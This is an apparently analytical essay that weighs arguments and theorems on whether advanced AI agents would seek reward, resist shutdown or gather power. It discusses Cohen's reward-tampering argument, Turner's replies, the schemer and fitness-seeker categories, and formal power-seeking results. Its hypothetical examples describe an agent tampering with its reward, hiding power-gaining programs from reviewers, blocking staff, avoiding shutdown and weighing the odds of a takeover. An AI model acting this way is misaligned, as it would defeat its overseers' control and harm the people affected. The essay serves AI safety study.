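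This is Bostrom's point about agents keeping their present goals, used here as a reason *not* to tamper. But Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, points out in a footnote that the robot would probably want to control the button anyway, to stop anyone else from using it to change its values. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. So even if Turner is right, his argument rules out only one of the motives for seizing the equipment that delivers reward.

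An obvious reply to Turner is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it must produce agents that want reward. He answers that, by the same reasoning, evolution must have produced people who want to pass on their genes as much as possible, because it selected our ancestors for doing so. Yet most of us do not organise our lives around having as many descendants as possible. If training rewards an agent for reaching a goal, and the goal is always the only red object in sight, training selects just as strongly for seeking red objects as for seeking reward.

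Some theorems show that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest possible reward, but they don't apply to people or AIs because they assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner says that if the theorems applied to people, we would eventually travel to the other side of the world to get a sufficiently rewarding drug.

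Turner still expects capable agents to have some weaker, secondary desire for reward. He also concedes that training on a broad mixture of tasks might strengthen reasoning about reward, since such reasoning would help with all of them, while a habit like grabbing rubbish helps with only one.

### Two different kinds of agent

In September 2023, Turner added a note saying that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, including REINFORCE and PPO. These methods adjust the policy directly, as in the ramp example, and do not rely on a separate model to predict what each action would lead to. Turner had already corrected the essay once, in November 2022. He had originally written that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, which he now says is not true in general of these methods. The corrected claim is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain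 kinds of situation.

The agent in Cohen's argument, by contrast, plans with a learned model and pursues reward because its designers programmed it to. Turner agrees about the extreme case of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. He says that AIXI would kill you and then collect reward forever, unless its reward was something like a constant. But he knows of no real system that training would push towards AIXI, so he considers this irrelevant in practice.

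So the two disagree less about planners that explicitly maximise predicted reward than their titles suggest, though Turner does think that his main lessons carry over to model-based agents, having looked at only a few such designs. The remaining dispute is about systems that training has shaped without anyone writing a goal into them, which Cohen and Hutter mean to include. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, their article in The Conversation, extends their claim, subject to the assumptions, to any reinforcement learning agent that can intervene in its feedback. Cohen also told Hear This Idea that developers could either design rational planning explicitly or "stumble through policy space" until they found it.

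### Learning the rules of a new game

In his main reply, Cohen returns to the agent that plays 50 rounds each of many unfamiliar video games and has to find out what raises the score in each. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he describes putting this example to his critics on Twitter. They answered that an agent could start, as people do, with expectations about what counts as success in a game and adjust them to the game at hand. Cohen thought this amounted to the same thing, because if the score measures success, looking for what causes success is looking for what causes reward. He argued that an agent that had learned this strategy in one setting would at least consider it in others, and would find that it worked there too. He reported that the critics had not answered, and that he could think of no valid reply.

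A commenter on the essay gave the example of a monk who works out that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation, and that taking it would change what he wanted. The monk could understand this and still refuse the drug because of that change. Similarly, an agent could learn from observation which *means* work while its final goals stay fixed. It might pursue a high score because it enjoys games or is competitive.

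Cohen answered that the agent's deeper reasons make no difference. We can predict that Edward Snowden would be arrested if he tried to enter the White House, even if we don't know why he wants to. Likewise, an agent that keeps revising its idea of success to match the reward it observes, and then pursues success, is deliberately optimising reward, whatever its ultimate reason.

The reason sometimes affects what the agent does, so this isn't always right. As another reader pointed out, a player who enjoys games doesn't want points from cheating. Suppose an agent discovers in the third round that a certain sequence of keys sets the score to 999,999. An agent that wants a high score will use it in the remaining 47 rounds, while one that wants to play well, and treats the score as information about the rules, will go on playing the game. The two agents could do equally well in every game without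 such a glitch, so we can't tell from success in those games which of them training has produced.

Cohen suggested in the interview that we drop the word "reward" and speak of any observation that an agent treats as evidence about its goal. For a chatbot, this might be a user saying aloud that an answer was perfect, which would give the chatbot a reason to interfere with what the microphone picks up. But we often treat something as evidence without wanting to fake it. A doctor uses a thermometer to check for a fever, and has no wish to cool the thermometer. She can tell the fever from the reading because she already has an idea of health that doesn't come from thermometers. Cohen's argument still works if an agent's only information about its goal comes from such readings. Whether the agent has another source depends on what it brings to the task, which the assumption about inductive bias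 covers.

### Whether people are a useful comparison

Turner thinks people learn many of their values by a process like reinforcement learning, yet most of us don't spend our lives trying to stimulate our brains' reward circuits. If so, a learner can be very capable without making reward its main aim.

Cohen replies that people are a poor comparison because evolution gave us many of our goals directly. His example is sexual attraction, which people feel before any experience could have rewarded it. If some of our goals never came from reward, it's no surprise that we don't pursue reward above all else. He suspects that we also have instincts that counteract tricks for producing pleasure, such as chewing food and spitting it out when we're already full.

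The commenter who gave the example of the monk says Cohen misread Turner and Pope's theory. The theory does include reward circuits fixed by the genome and learning that doesn't depend on reward. Turner and Pope find it implausible that genes could pick out an abstract concept such as death in an adult brain, where it has no predictable location, and attach a fear to it. But Cohen's example of attraction is good evidence that genes do something similar for at least one fairly complex concept.

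Research on human learning supports part of what the critics told Cohen on Twitter. *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Gershman, 2015) describes how people use what they know about a restaurant to predict whether they'll like a new dish there. So people do approach unfamiliar options with strong expectations. But these expectations help people find rewarding things quickly, and a reward-seeker would benefit from them as much as anyone.

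Turner's view of people is more mixed than his title suggests. In a footnote, he guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. By his definition, that looks a lot like choosing reward over the task, although he says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the reward signals in the brain. He also calls the human case the strongest remaining evidence that agents can value reward for its own sake. Human behaviour seems to show that reward needn't become a learner's main goal, but we can infer very little from it about how often reward would become the main goal of a machine with no childhood or instincts.

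### Which motives training favours

Training could make the hospital robot want at least three different things. It could want the nurse's points, or something that usually came with them, such as an empty trolley. It could also want patients to get their medicine, as the hospital intended. On an ordinary day, the robot would deliver the medicine in all three cases. But a robot that wants points will enter its own if someone leaves the terminal unlocked, and one that wants an empty trolley may tip the medicine into a bin. One that wants patients to get their medicine will do neither, though it might still block the technician's door.

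In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a way to reason about these possibilities, which they call the behavioral selection model. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, restates it. The model asks which patterns of thinking lead an AI to act, during training, in ways that make those same patterns survive into deployment. The post gives three main answers:

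- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something closely tied to it, such as reward.
- Schemers have some other long-term goal, which could be almost anything, and play along in training because surviving it will give them power to pursue that goal later.
- Kludges have a jumble of aims that happened to work in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that handles only the known tests.

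Cohen's agent is a fitness-seeker, and the robot that wants an empty trolley has one of the aims that might make up a kludge. A schemer is harder to classify because it seeks reward while doing so is useful and may stop afterwards.

The intended goal is missing from this list because, whenever the reward contains mistakes, an agent that exploits them scores higher than one that does what the designers meant. Suppose the medicine is going to be late on one trip in 50. A late delivery earns 6 points, but falsely reporting a prompt one would earn 10. A robot that cares only about patients has no reason to lie, so it loses 4 points on that trip, or 0.08 points per trip on average. This loss is tiny, but it always pushes training in the same direction. Whether such a small push would replace the intended goal depends on how strong that goal was to begin with and how long training continues.

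All the patterns on the list behave the same way in training if they are fully successful, so watching an AI exploit errors in its reward doesn't reveal which of them it has. The post argues that the difference matters a great deal after training. A coherent reward-seeker that became more capable would look for new ways to get reward, including manipulating people or taking control. A kludge probably wouldn't carry out a competent plan unlike anything in its training. Cohen's conclusion would therefore follow much more easily for a coherent reward-seeker than for a kludge.

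Cohen expects the kludges to lose out as training improves. In an interview with Hear This Idea, he said that evolution is a slow optimiser that has to try everything out in the real world. Sperm banks haven't existed long enough to have much effect on human desires. A computer with a good model of the world could simulate sperm banks in advance, calculate that the old desires would no longer maximise the number of descendants, and adjust them. A modern training algorithm could do the same with an AI's stand-ins for reward.

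This is a good reason to think that the comparison with evolution understates the danger, but it applies only if the imagined situations include tampering and the algorithm counts the tampered signal as a success. If developers leave tampering out, nothing in training distinguishes the stand-ins from reward. If they include it and score it as a failure, training will discourage tampering, at least in the forms they thought of.

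Olli Järviniemi, one of the reviewers of Turner's essay, praised it, then withdrew his review and later reinstated it with a clarification. He still agrees that reward doesn't become the goal by definition, but he now considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely and is unsure how strategic they will become. The behavioral selection model doesn't settle this either. According to the follow-up post, the model leaves out how an AI might change its motives by reflecting on them, which could be the dominant influence, and how AIs might shape each other's motives through something like culture.

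Turner's objection, then, is weak when applied to a planner programmed to maximise predicted reward. In a system trained by policy gradients, however, reward-seeking is one of several outcomes compatible with good performance, and none of these arguments shows that it is the most probable.

### Whether the agent would test its beliefs

The second assumption is that an advanced agent will probably understand what it gains and loses by learning, and act accordingly. Agents can fail at this. One of the interviewers described a video game in which the player has to reach a star that is always at the right-hand edge of the screen. An agent might learn simply to go right, without testing whether its reward comes from going right or from reaching the star, and keep going right after someone moves the star.

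Cohen regards this as a limit on how advanced such an agent can be. A more advanced agent would test whichever explanation seemed more likely and change its behaviour if no reward came.

He also accepts in his essay that some developers might violate the assumption by accident, because they keep their systems close to an imitation of people for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Even so, it's hard to see how an agent could be extremely competent in unfamiliar situations if it never investigated anything. But it might investigate markets and diseases very well without investigating what its reward depends on, particularly if it isn't pursuing reward. The assumption is therefore plausible as a claim about competence, but it relies on the first assumption to explain why the agent would investigate its reward.

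### How strong a bias would be enough

The third assumption is that an advanced agent is unlikely to start with a large bias against the proximal model, in which its reward is whatever the camera sees. Cohen says in the interview that the bias would have to be "enormous".

That may be the wrong word. A common way to favour simple hypotheses is to halve their starting probability for every extra binary digit needed to write them down. In the earlier example with a test that lost the agent 0.1 points, the agent skipped the test only if it was more than 99% sure of the distal model, on which its reward is the number on the box. If the proximal model needed seven more digits than the distal one, the odds against it would be 128 to 1, which is enough for the agent to skip the test. If the agent cared about a million times as many future steps, it would skip the test only if the proximal model's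 probability was below one in 100 million. That would take 27 extra digits, about as much information as a computer uses to store four typed letters.

The sum is only illustrative, and either side can use it. A critic can say that a modest difference in complexity would protect us even from an agent that looks very far ahead. Cohen can say that an agent that already has a detailed model of cameras and computers may need hardly any extra digits to describe the proximal model. Nobody knows how to count these digits for a neural network.

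Training on human text makes the question harder. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that current systems have to learn early what people mean by concepts such as helpfulness and honesty, which makes these concepts more likely to structure what the systems want. If so, a system might start reinforcement learning with something like the doctor's independent idea of health. The essay admits that a system can understand a concept without caring about it. Cohen, however, expects developers to give many advanced agents ready-made models of the world, and thinks this will make the proximal model easier for them to consider. Both effects could be real, and it is unclear which would be stronger.

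Another approach goes back to Omohundro's remedy, which is to give the agent a goal about the world rather than about its inputs. Arbital's *Environmental goals* sketches a toy version of this problem, in which hidden variables describe the environment and the agent sees only a complicated function of them, like the picture from a video camera. The difficulty is making the agent care about the hidden variables.

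Designers might also try to break the tie by telling the agent what reward it would have received in situations that never happened, for instance that covering the camera would have earned nothing. Cohen objects in his essay that people would have to understand every such situation correctly. In one such situation, the agent could secretly start other programs that gain power on its behalf while making its own records look normal. A person who saw only those records would rate the situation highly. The agent would then learn that a situation is good if it looks good to such a person, and it would have a reason to control what that person sees.

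This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks better feedback alone would solve the problem. But it doesn't rule out that training could produce a sufficient bias in other ways, such as through the concepts a system has learned from text. Of the first four assumptions, this is perhaps the one the arguments leave most uncertain.

### Testing while people watch

The fourth assumption is that the agent would lose little by running a test. People could try to make it lose more by watching it closely and punishing anything that looked like tampering. Cohen again replies that a strategic agent would avoid anything people might notice in time to respond.

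Some researchers have proposed that a person approve every action before the agent carries it out. Cohen says this would add basically no safety against a dangerously advanced agent, because gaining power already requires actions that don't look suspicious. That seems too strong for the first small test. An agent that wants to hold a sheet of paper in front of a camera would have to explain why, and a reviewer who can refuse anything odd may prevent many of the simplest tests.

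A bigger problem for the critics is that the agent might learn what determines its reward without doing anything. Cameras get dirty, and a program that reads digits will sometimes mistake an 8 for a 3. Whenever this happens, the agent receives the wrong number as its reward and learns that the number on the box did not determine it. Because the agent did nothing to cause the error, there is no misconduct to punish. People could correct the reward later, but the agent might then conclude that reward depends on the corrected record, which would give it a reason to influence whoever keeps that record.

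So supervision can rule out clumsy tests, but it offers much less protection from an agent that can afford to wait for an accident.

### From tampering to total control

So far, the agent has only learned that it could gain by tampering. One commenter on Cohen's essay followed the argument this far but did not see how it led to catastrophe without further assumptions. In the University of Oxford summary, the competition for energy also depends on two assumptions. The step from tampering to catastrophe depends mostly on the last two assumptions on Cohen's list.

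The fifth assumption is that if we can't rule something out, it is probably possible. This inference looks weak. We can't prove that no series of emails would persuade a central bank to hand over its reserves, but this is hardly evidence that such a series exists. Cohen can reply that the number of possible plans is vast. There are more than 10¹⁴¹ possible messages of just 100 letters, and it would be surprising if none of the plans open to an agent with internet access could give it lasting control. But the agent also has to find a plan that works, and almost all of those messages are gibberish. Cohen told Hear This Idea that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably discover such a plan if there was one. That is an extra claim about the agent's abilities, which doesn't follow from the number of plans.

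Even if an agent has a plan for taking control, it may prefer not to risk it. Suppose it earns 0.9 points a step by doing its job and expects to continue for 1,000 steps, for a total of 900. A successful takeover would bring 1 point a step, or 1,000 in total, and a failed one would bring nothing, so the agent gains by trying only if its chance of success is above 90%. An agent with poor prospects under human control has much less to lose. If it expects people to replace it after 100 steps, its job would bring only 90 points, while a successful takeover would still bring 1,000, so an attempt is worthwhile at any chance above 9%.

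This suggests that we might make takeover unattractive by treating such agents well. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy are dangerous only when the AI's best way to satisfy them is to get around its developers' control. It compares such preferences to human hunger, which evolution made very important to us and which most people can now satisfy fairly cheaply. On this view, developers could simply give an AI that wanted reward plenty of it.

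Cohen's agent would be difficult to satisfy in this way, because it always gains something from making its reward a little more secure. But it would still have to compare risks. If it thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that people will stop its reward, it has no reason to attempt a takeover that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. However, the chance of failure should fall as the agent becomes more capable, while the chance that people will stop its reward depends on how far it can trust us. Generous treatment might therefore work for a long time and then stop working, perhaps without much warning.

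The sixth assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible. But greater intelligence does not always make winning possible. A competent player at noughts and crosses can always force a draw, however intelligent the opponent. In other contests, a cleverer player can lose because the opponent started with far more resources, and people would start with control of all the power stations. One of the interviewers similarly argued that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, although such groups are in some ways much more capable than any individual. Cohen agreed that taking over the world is very hard.

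He doubts that several equally capable AIs would hold each other back. He expects them to cooperate, since a defence against comets would protect the rewards of each, and none would gain by leaving people in charge. When an interviewer proposed an AI whose purpose was to thwart another, he called this very unstable. If both AIs act mainly by talking to people, the first to lose people's trust loses its main way of acting, and the other no longer has an opponent. This is plausible for two rivals, but it is less clear that it holds for many AIs with different designs and owners, some of which may not want reward at all.

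Cohen counts an agent as sufficiently advanced only if it could take over the world, so these doubts mainly affect how far beyond human ability such an agent would have to be, and therefore when anyone might build one. He thinks it extremely unlikely that such agents are too hard to build. He told the Hear This Idea podcast that building one could plausibly take another 80 years, though he didn't think that particularly likely.

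## Theorems showing that most goals favour keeping options open

Cohen's argument applies only to an agent that pursues its reward. A second group of arguments assumes no particular goal. These arguments rely on counting how many of the possible goals in a fixed environment would give the agent a reason to stay switched on or keep its options open.

The best-known result of this kind is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which proves that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. A reward function here assigns a number to every situation and represents whatever the agent is trying to achieve.

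### A world made of states

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds. Each has a list of states, a list of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state based only on the present state and the action. A Markov decision process normally includes rewards too, but Turner and colleagues leave them out at first so that they can keep the world fixed and vary the goal.

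Suppose the hospital robot is in a hallway. If it turns left, it enters a small lobby with doors to two rooms. If it turns right, it enters a large lobby with doors to three other rooms. Every door locks behind it, so it stays forever in whichever room it chooses. This world has eight states: the hallway, two lobbies and five rooms.

Reward depends only on where the robot is, so a policy's value depends only on how often the robot visits each state, with later visits counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that starts in the small lobby, then enters a room and stays there, makes one visit to the lobby and the equivalent of nine to the room, because 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9. Turner and colleagues call such a list of discounted visits a visit distribution, and they represent the agent's options in a state by the set of visit distributions available from it. The robot has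 two options in the small lobby and three in the large one.

### A formula for power

Turner and colleagues measure power, the ability to achieve a range of goals, by working out how well the agent could do from a given state under each reward function, and then taking the average:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

In this formula, s is the state and γ is the discount factor. V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward that any policy could earn from s under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. E is the average over reward functions, weighted by how probable we think each one is. The totals grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so the fraction at the front puts power on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

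For example, suppose the small lobby has a reward of 0.2 and the better of its two rooms has a reward of 0.7. The best policy earns 0.2 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.5. Subtracting 0.2 leaves 6.3, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.7, the reward of the better room. So the power of a lobby is the reward of its best room, averaged over reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, a lobby with two rooms has a power of 2/3, a lobby with three rooms has a power of 3/4, and a state the robot can never leave has a power of 1/2.

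These figures depend on which goals we consider likely. If we were certain that the robot valued only being switched off, the off state would have the most power. The formula also counts policies the agent could never find. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues point out that one of your possible policies is to choose the winning lottery ticket, though it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They offer a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about, so an agent can also gain power by learning.

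### Copies and votes

To say that one state offers more options than another, we need a way to compare options that lead to different places. The large lobby has none of the small lobby's rooms, but it has the same arrangement of rooms plus one extra. If we swap the names of the two lobbies, and swap the small lobby's two rooms with two of the large lobby's three, every option in the small lobby becomes an option in the large one. In such cases, Turner and colleagues say that the large lobby's options contain a copy of the small lobby's. The renaming can only exchange pairs of states and must leave the rest unchanged.

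The copy must match in timing as well as number. If a long corridor separated the large lobby from its rooms, the robot would take longer to reach them, and no renaming would turn the small lobby's options into the large lobby's. Turner and colleagues accept that such exact symmetries are hard to satisfy.

They also need a definition of "most", since there are infinitely many reward functions. Rearranging the eight rewards of any one function among the eight states gives up to 40,320 reward functions, a set that Turner and colleagues call an orbit. "Most" reward functions favour, for example, turning right over turning left if, in every orbit, at least as many functions favour right as favour left.

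So "most" in this sense can be as little as a tie. Every deal also counts equally, however likely anyone is to build an agent with that reward function. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some deals may be more likely than others in practice.

### The two central theorems

According to the first theorem, if the options in one state contain a copy of the options in another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor. The copy can leave out options that could never be the single best choice. The large lobby therefore has at least as much power as the small one for most reward functions.

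According to the second theorem, keeping options open tends to be optimal. The theorem applies to two actions when the options after one contain a copy of the options after the other, and the agent can reach the states beyond each action only by choosing that action now. The action with more options is then optimal for at least as many reward functions in every orbit as the other action. The hallway meets the second condition, because the robot can reach the large lobby only by turning right and the small one only by turning left. If the agent also can't come back after choosing the action with fewer options, the action with more options tends to lead to more power.

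The proof pairs each deal of the cards that favours turning left with one that favours turning right. It swaps the cards of the two lobbies, and swaps the cards of the small lobby's rooms with those of two rooms on the right. Everything that made left attractive is now on the right, so the new deal favours right. Two different deals never become the same deal after the swaps, so at least as many deals favour right as favour left.

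Keeping options open can be harmless. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase would permanently remove some options, so their theorem suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it straight away.

Turner and colleagues show that the action that gives an agent more power can be the one it is less likely to choose, so the two theorems can't be merged into the claim that agents tend to choose whichever action gives them more power. In one of their environments, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3, yet north-east is the best choice with probability 2/3. North gives access to every final outcome worth choosing that north-east does, and to others, but for most reward functions it is a detour. Tarsney, who works in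 a more general framework, also doubts that power alone lets us predict much.

### One way to be off and three ways to be on

The timing requirement makes these theorems awkward to apply to shutdown, which may take effect sooner or later than the alternatives. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by considering an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future. The steps before a final state then make no difference, because a finite number of steps doesn't change an average over infinitely many. Such agents tend to prefer a larger set of final states to a smaller one if the larger set contains a copy of the smaller and the two sets don't overlap.

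Suppose the robot has finished its deliveries. It can switch itself off permanently, or it can stay on and then choose to remain forever in the ward, the pharmacy or the charging bay. We can assign four different rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 0, to these four endings in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Switching off gets the highest reward in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 of them, since that is how many ways we can arrange the other three rewards. Staying on is better in the other 18.

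We can also get the 18 by swapping rewards. In each of the 6 assignments that favour switching off, we can exchange the 10 with the reward of the ward, the pharmacy or the charging bay. This gives three new assignments each time, and all 18 are different and favour staying on.

Like the earlier figure of two in three, 18 in 24 is a count of reward assignments, not the probability that an actual robot stays on. Suppose that nine hospitals in ten want robots that switch off after work, and manage to give them one of the 6 assignments that favour it, while the tenth gives its robot one of the other 18. A randomly chosen hospital's robot then has a 10% chance of preferring to stay on, even though 18 of the 24 possible assignments favour doing so. Turner and colleagues similarly say that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't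 reward harmful power-seeking.

By the same count, the robot does best to end up somewhere other than the ward under 18 of the 24 assignments. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that agents maximising average reward tend not to stay forever in any one particular state. The robot can visit the ward and leave again, but it can't leave shutdown, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether to end up anywhere else.

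The imbalance can be much greater than three to one. In the video game *Pac-Man*, a player who runs into a nearby ghost can reach only the "game over" state, while one who escapes can reach thousands of other outcomes. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even though hardly any resemble the game's own score.

### Where the proof stops

The shutdown theorem assumes a finite world in which the agent always knows what state it is in and follows an optimal policy. It also assumes that the agent cannot leave the shutdown state and cares only about its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues leave to later work whether the same count holds for an agent that discounts the future very slightly.

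Assuming that an agent maximises its average reward also means that one-off penalties don't affect its choices. A robot that loses 4 points for obstructing a member of staff might leave the technician's door alone if it adds up its points over a single day. If it maximises its average over an unlimited future, it will ignore the loss, because losing 4 points once doesn't change that average. To deter it, the designers would have to lower the reward for every later step in the ward if the robot had got there by blocking the door. They would then have to treat "in the ward after blocking the door" as a separate state with its own reward.

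Turner and colleagues also say that average-maximising agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, where physically possible. They conjecture that, when the discount factor is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Thorstad objects that they offer little argument for this conjecture.

The proof can't establish the conjecture as it stands, because the formula for power measures only one agent's options, regardless of whether they come from a charged battery or from somebody else's power station. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when, or even whether, power-seeking policies tend to disempower others. They also warn that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

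### Agents that do not choose the best option

Real systems rarely follow optimal policies, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the counting argument does not depend on optimality. They call a decision rule retargetable if changing an adjustable setting, such as a list of rewards, can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

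More precisely, suppose every setting that makes the rule favour switching off has n rearrangements that make the rule favour staying on, and that all the rearranged settings are different. Then at least n times as many settings favour staying on as favour switching off. In the robot's case n is 3, which gives the 18 against 6. The earlier theorem guaranteed only that at least as many settings favour staying on as switching off. Turner and colleagues had guessed that at least 500 times as many settings would favour a path with 500 times as many options, and the later paper proves it.

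The following table applies five decision rules to the robot's four endings. For each rule, it shows how many of the 24 assignments make the robot more likely to stay on, more likely to switch off, or equally likely to do either.

| How the robot chooses its ending | More likely on | Equally likely | More likely off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest reward | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| The lowest reward | 18 | 0 | 6 |
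| At random from those worth at least 5 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| At random from all four | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Always off | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The third rule is a simple form of satisficing, or accepting anything good enough. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency also holds for quantilizers that start with every option equally likely, and for agents that choose better outcomes more often without always choosing the best. The last rule in the table is the only one that doesn't show the tendency, because changing the rewards doesn't affect it.

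This is a gain, because critics can no longer dismiss the result just by pointing out that no AI system is a perfect maximiser. But the table also makes the result look less like a discovery about intelligence or motivation. A robot that chooses its outcome by drawing one of four slips from a hat has no interest in survival. It stays on three times in four only because three of the slips name outcomes in which it stays on. The robot still needs some competence, since if it draws "pharmacy" it must be able to get there. The theorem therefore relaxes the assumption about how the agent chooses an outcome more than the assumption that it can bring the outcome about.

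Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the importance of competence with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, a well-known learning method, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever rewards it is trained on. A hypothetical learner that can also explore three neighbouring rooms could find a key in the first room and a sword outside it. If the key is worth more than the sword, the learner may stay in the first room, but exchanging the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli therefore speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and they argue that the agents of 2022 weren't dangerous because they couldn't learn such complicated behaviour.

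In the same game, the result depends heavily on what we choose to rearrange. At the start the player has five possible actions. Suppose that all of them except climbing down the ladder lead to death. If the setting attaches rewards to actions, most settings favour death, because four of the five actions are fatal. If it attaches rewards to later outcomes, most settings favour climbing down, because many more outcomes are open to a living player. Turner and Tadepalli consider rules that attach rewards to actions less worrying and less useful in practice. They are probably right, because people usually want an agent that achieves results rather than one that likes pressing a particular button. But this is a judgement about which systems people will build, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

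Given Turner's doubts about whether training makes agents want reward, applying the theorem to a trained system requires the further assumption that changing the rewards in training would change the system's goals correspondingly. Turner and Tadepalli think it would, but label this speculation. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to supply part of the missing connection between the theorem and trained systems.

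### Taking resources from a region nobody asked about

In an earlier paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model resources directly to test Omohundro's claim that agents with harmless goals would still gather them. They look for conditions under which an agent would take resources from a part of the world it doesn't care about, rather than counting goals.

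The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and the resources it spends there determine which actions it can take. Resources include energy, matter and technology. Some actions produce new resources, which the agent can spend elsewhere. The agent gives each region's final state a value, adds up these values, and chooses the plan with the highest total.

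The result depends on several assumptions in this set-up. The regions affect one another only through the resources the agent moves between them. Extra resources never do harm, because they can only add to the available actions. Only the final state counts, so the agent loses nothing by taking a long time and can't care how it gets there. Because the total is a simple sum, the agent also can't care how one region compares with another.

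Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it needs some resources to start but gives them all back and produces something extra, as solar panels eventually do. If the agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch, and its best plan leaves the necessary resources unused, then at least one optimal plan takes something from that region. This conclusion is weak, because another plan that takes nothing may be just as good. But if the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, *every* optimal plan takes something from the region.

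The last of their theorems covers an agent that cares a little about the region. Suppose the hospital robot can score at most 50 points elsewhere without resources from the hospital garden, but could score 60 with them. If the best possible state of the garden is worth 4 points more to the robot than the worst, every optimal plan takes resources from the garden, since 60 is more than 50 + 4. If it is worth 15 points more, the theorem no longer applies, and the robot may leave the garden alone.

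Even when the theorem applies, the agent might take only something as minor as a fallen branch. To show an agent using up a whole region, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy world called the Bit Universe, where every region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent wants 1s in the regions it cares about. It can burn any digit, permanently destroying it, to get a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose it cares about a region with four 0s and not about a neighbouring region with four digits. Using only the first region, it would have to burn two of the 0s to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns the whole neighbouring region instead, it can turn all four 0s into 1s.

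An agent that does care about the neighbouring region still changes it, by turning the digits there into 1s or burning them for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest thinking of that region as where people live. People's preferences are complicated and have nothing to do with the agent's, so the result is unlikely to suit them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reject the objection that a powerful agent would have no need to bother us because space contains far more energy than the Earth. They answer that plentiful energy elsewhere is no reason to leave ours behind. A critic would have to show that the agent would lose more than it gained by taking the Earth's resources. They find this implausible, because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold roughly another 100 million.

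This is a good answer if the agent can always use more energy. But in the Bit Universe, an agent with only one 0 left to change would burn one digit and have no reason to burn more. The proof that the agent uses up essentially the whole neighbouring region requires at least as many 0s elsewhere as the region has digits. So the model assumes that the agent has a use for all the energy in the region.

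In the model, an agent would also trade with people as long as trading gained it more than taking what it wanted. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect this to protect us only while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But the model cannot properly represent a contest between the agent and humanity, because it can include other agents only if the main agent has some way to predict the results of its own actions when they are present.

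Benson-Tilsen and Soares call their model simple and say its theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. They note that no real system could literally maximise expected utility, and that their agent stands outside the universe it acts on, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that a result like theirs is really about how an agent weighs one value against another. The garden example supports him, because the robot's decision to raid the garden depends on whether it values the garden at 4 points or 15, and the model gives no way to determine which value a real agent would assign.

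## Whether more power helps almost any goal

The theorems about power and resources all assume a particular kind of world. Two philosophers drop that assumption and ask what we could predict about an agent if we knew that it chose sensible means to its ends but we had no idea what those ends were.

### Drawing an agent's desires at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires by giving each way the world might turn out a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies her. For the sake of argument, he grants that Sia has desires and that, unless someone designs them carefully, we should treat them as a random draw. We then have no reason to expect one world to satisfy her better than another. She is as likely to value a world a given amount above the average as the same amount below it, and we learn nothing about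 how much she values one world from how much she values another.

Suppose Sia must make a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences. Gallow proves that she is equally likely to prefer either, however much money or safety one of them brings. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent, symmetrical quantities, so it is as likely to be positive as negative. If there are more than two acts, Sia must prefer her favourite to each of the others, so no act in a single decision has more than an even chance of being her favourite.

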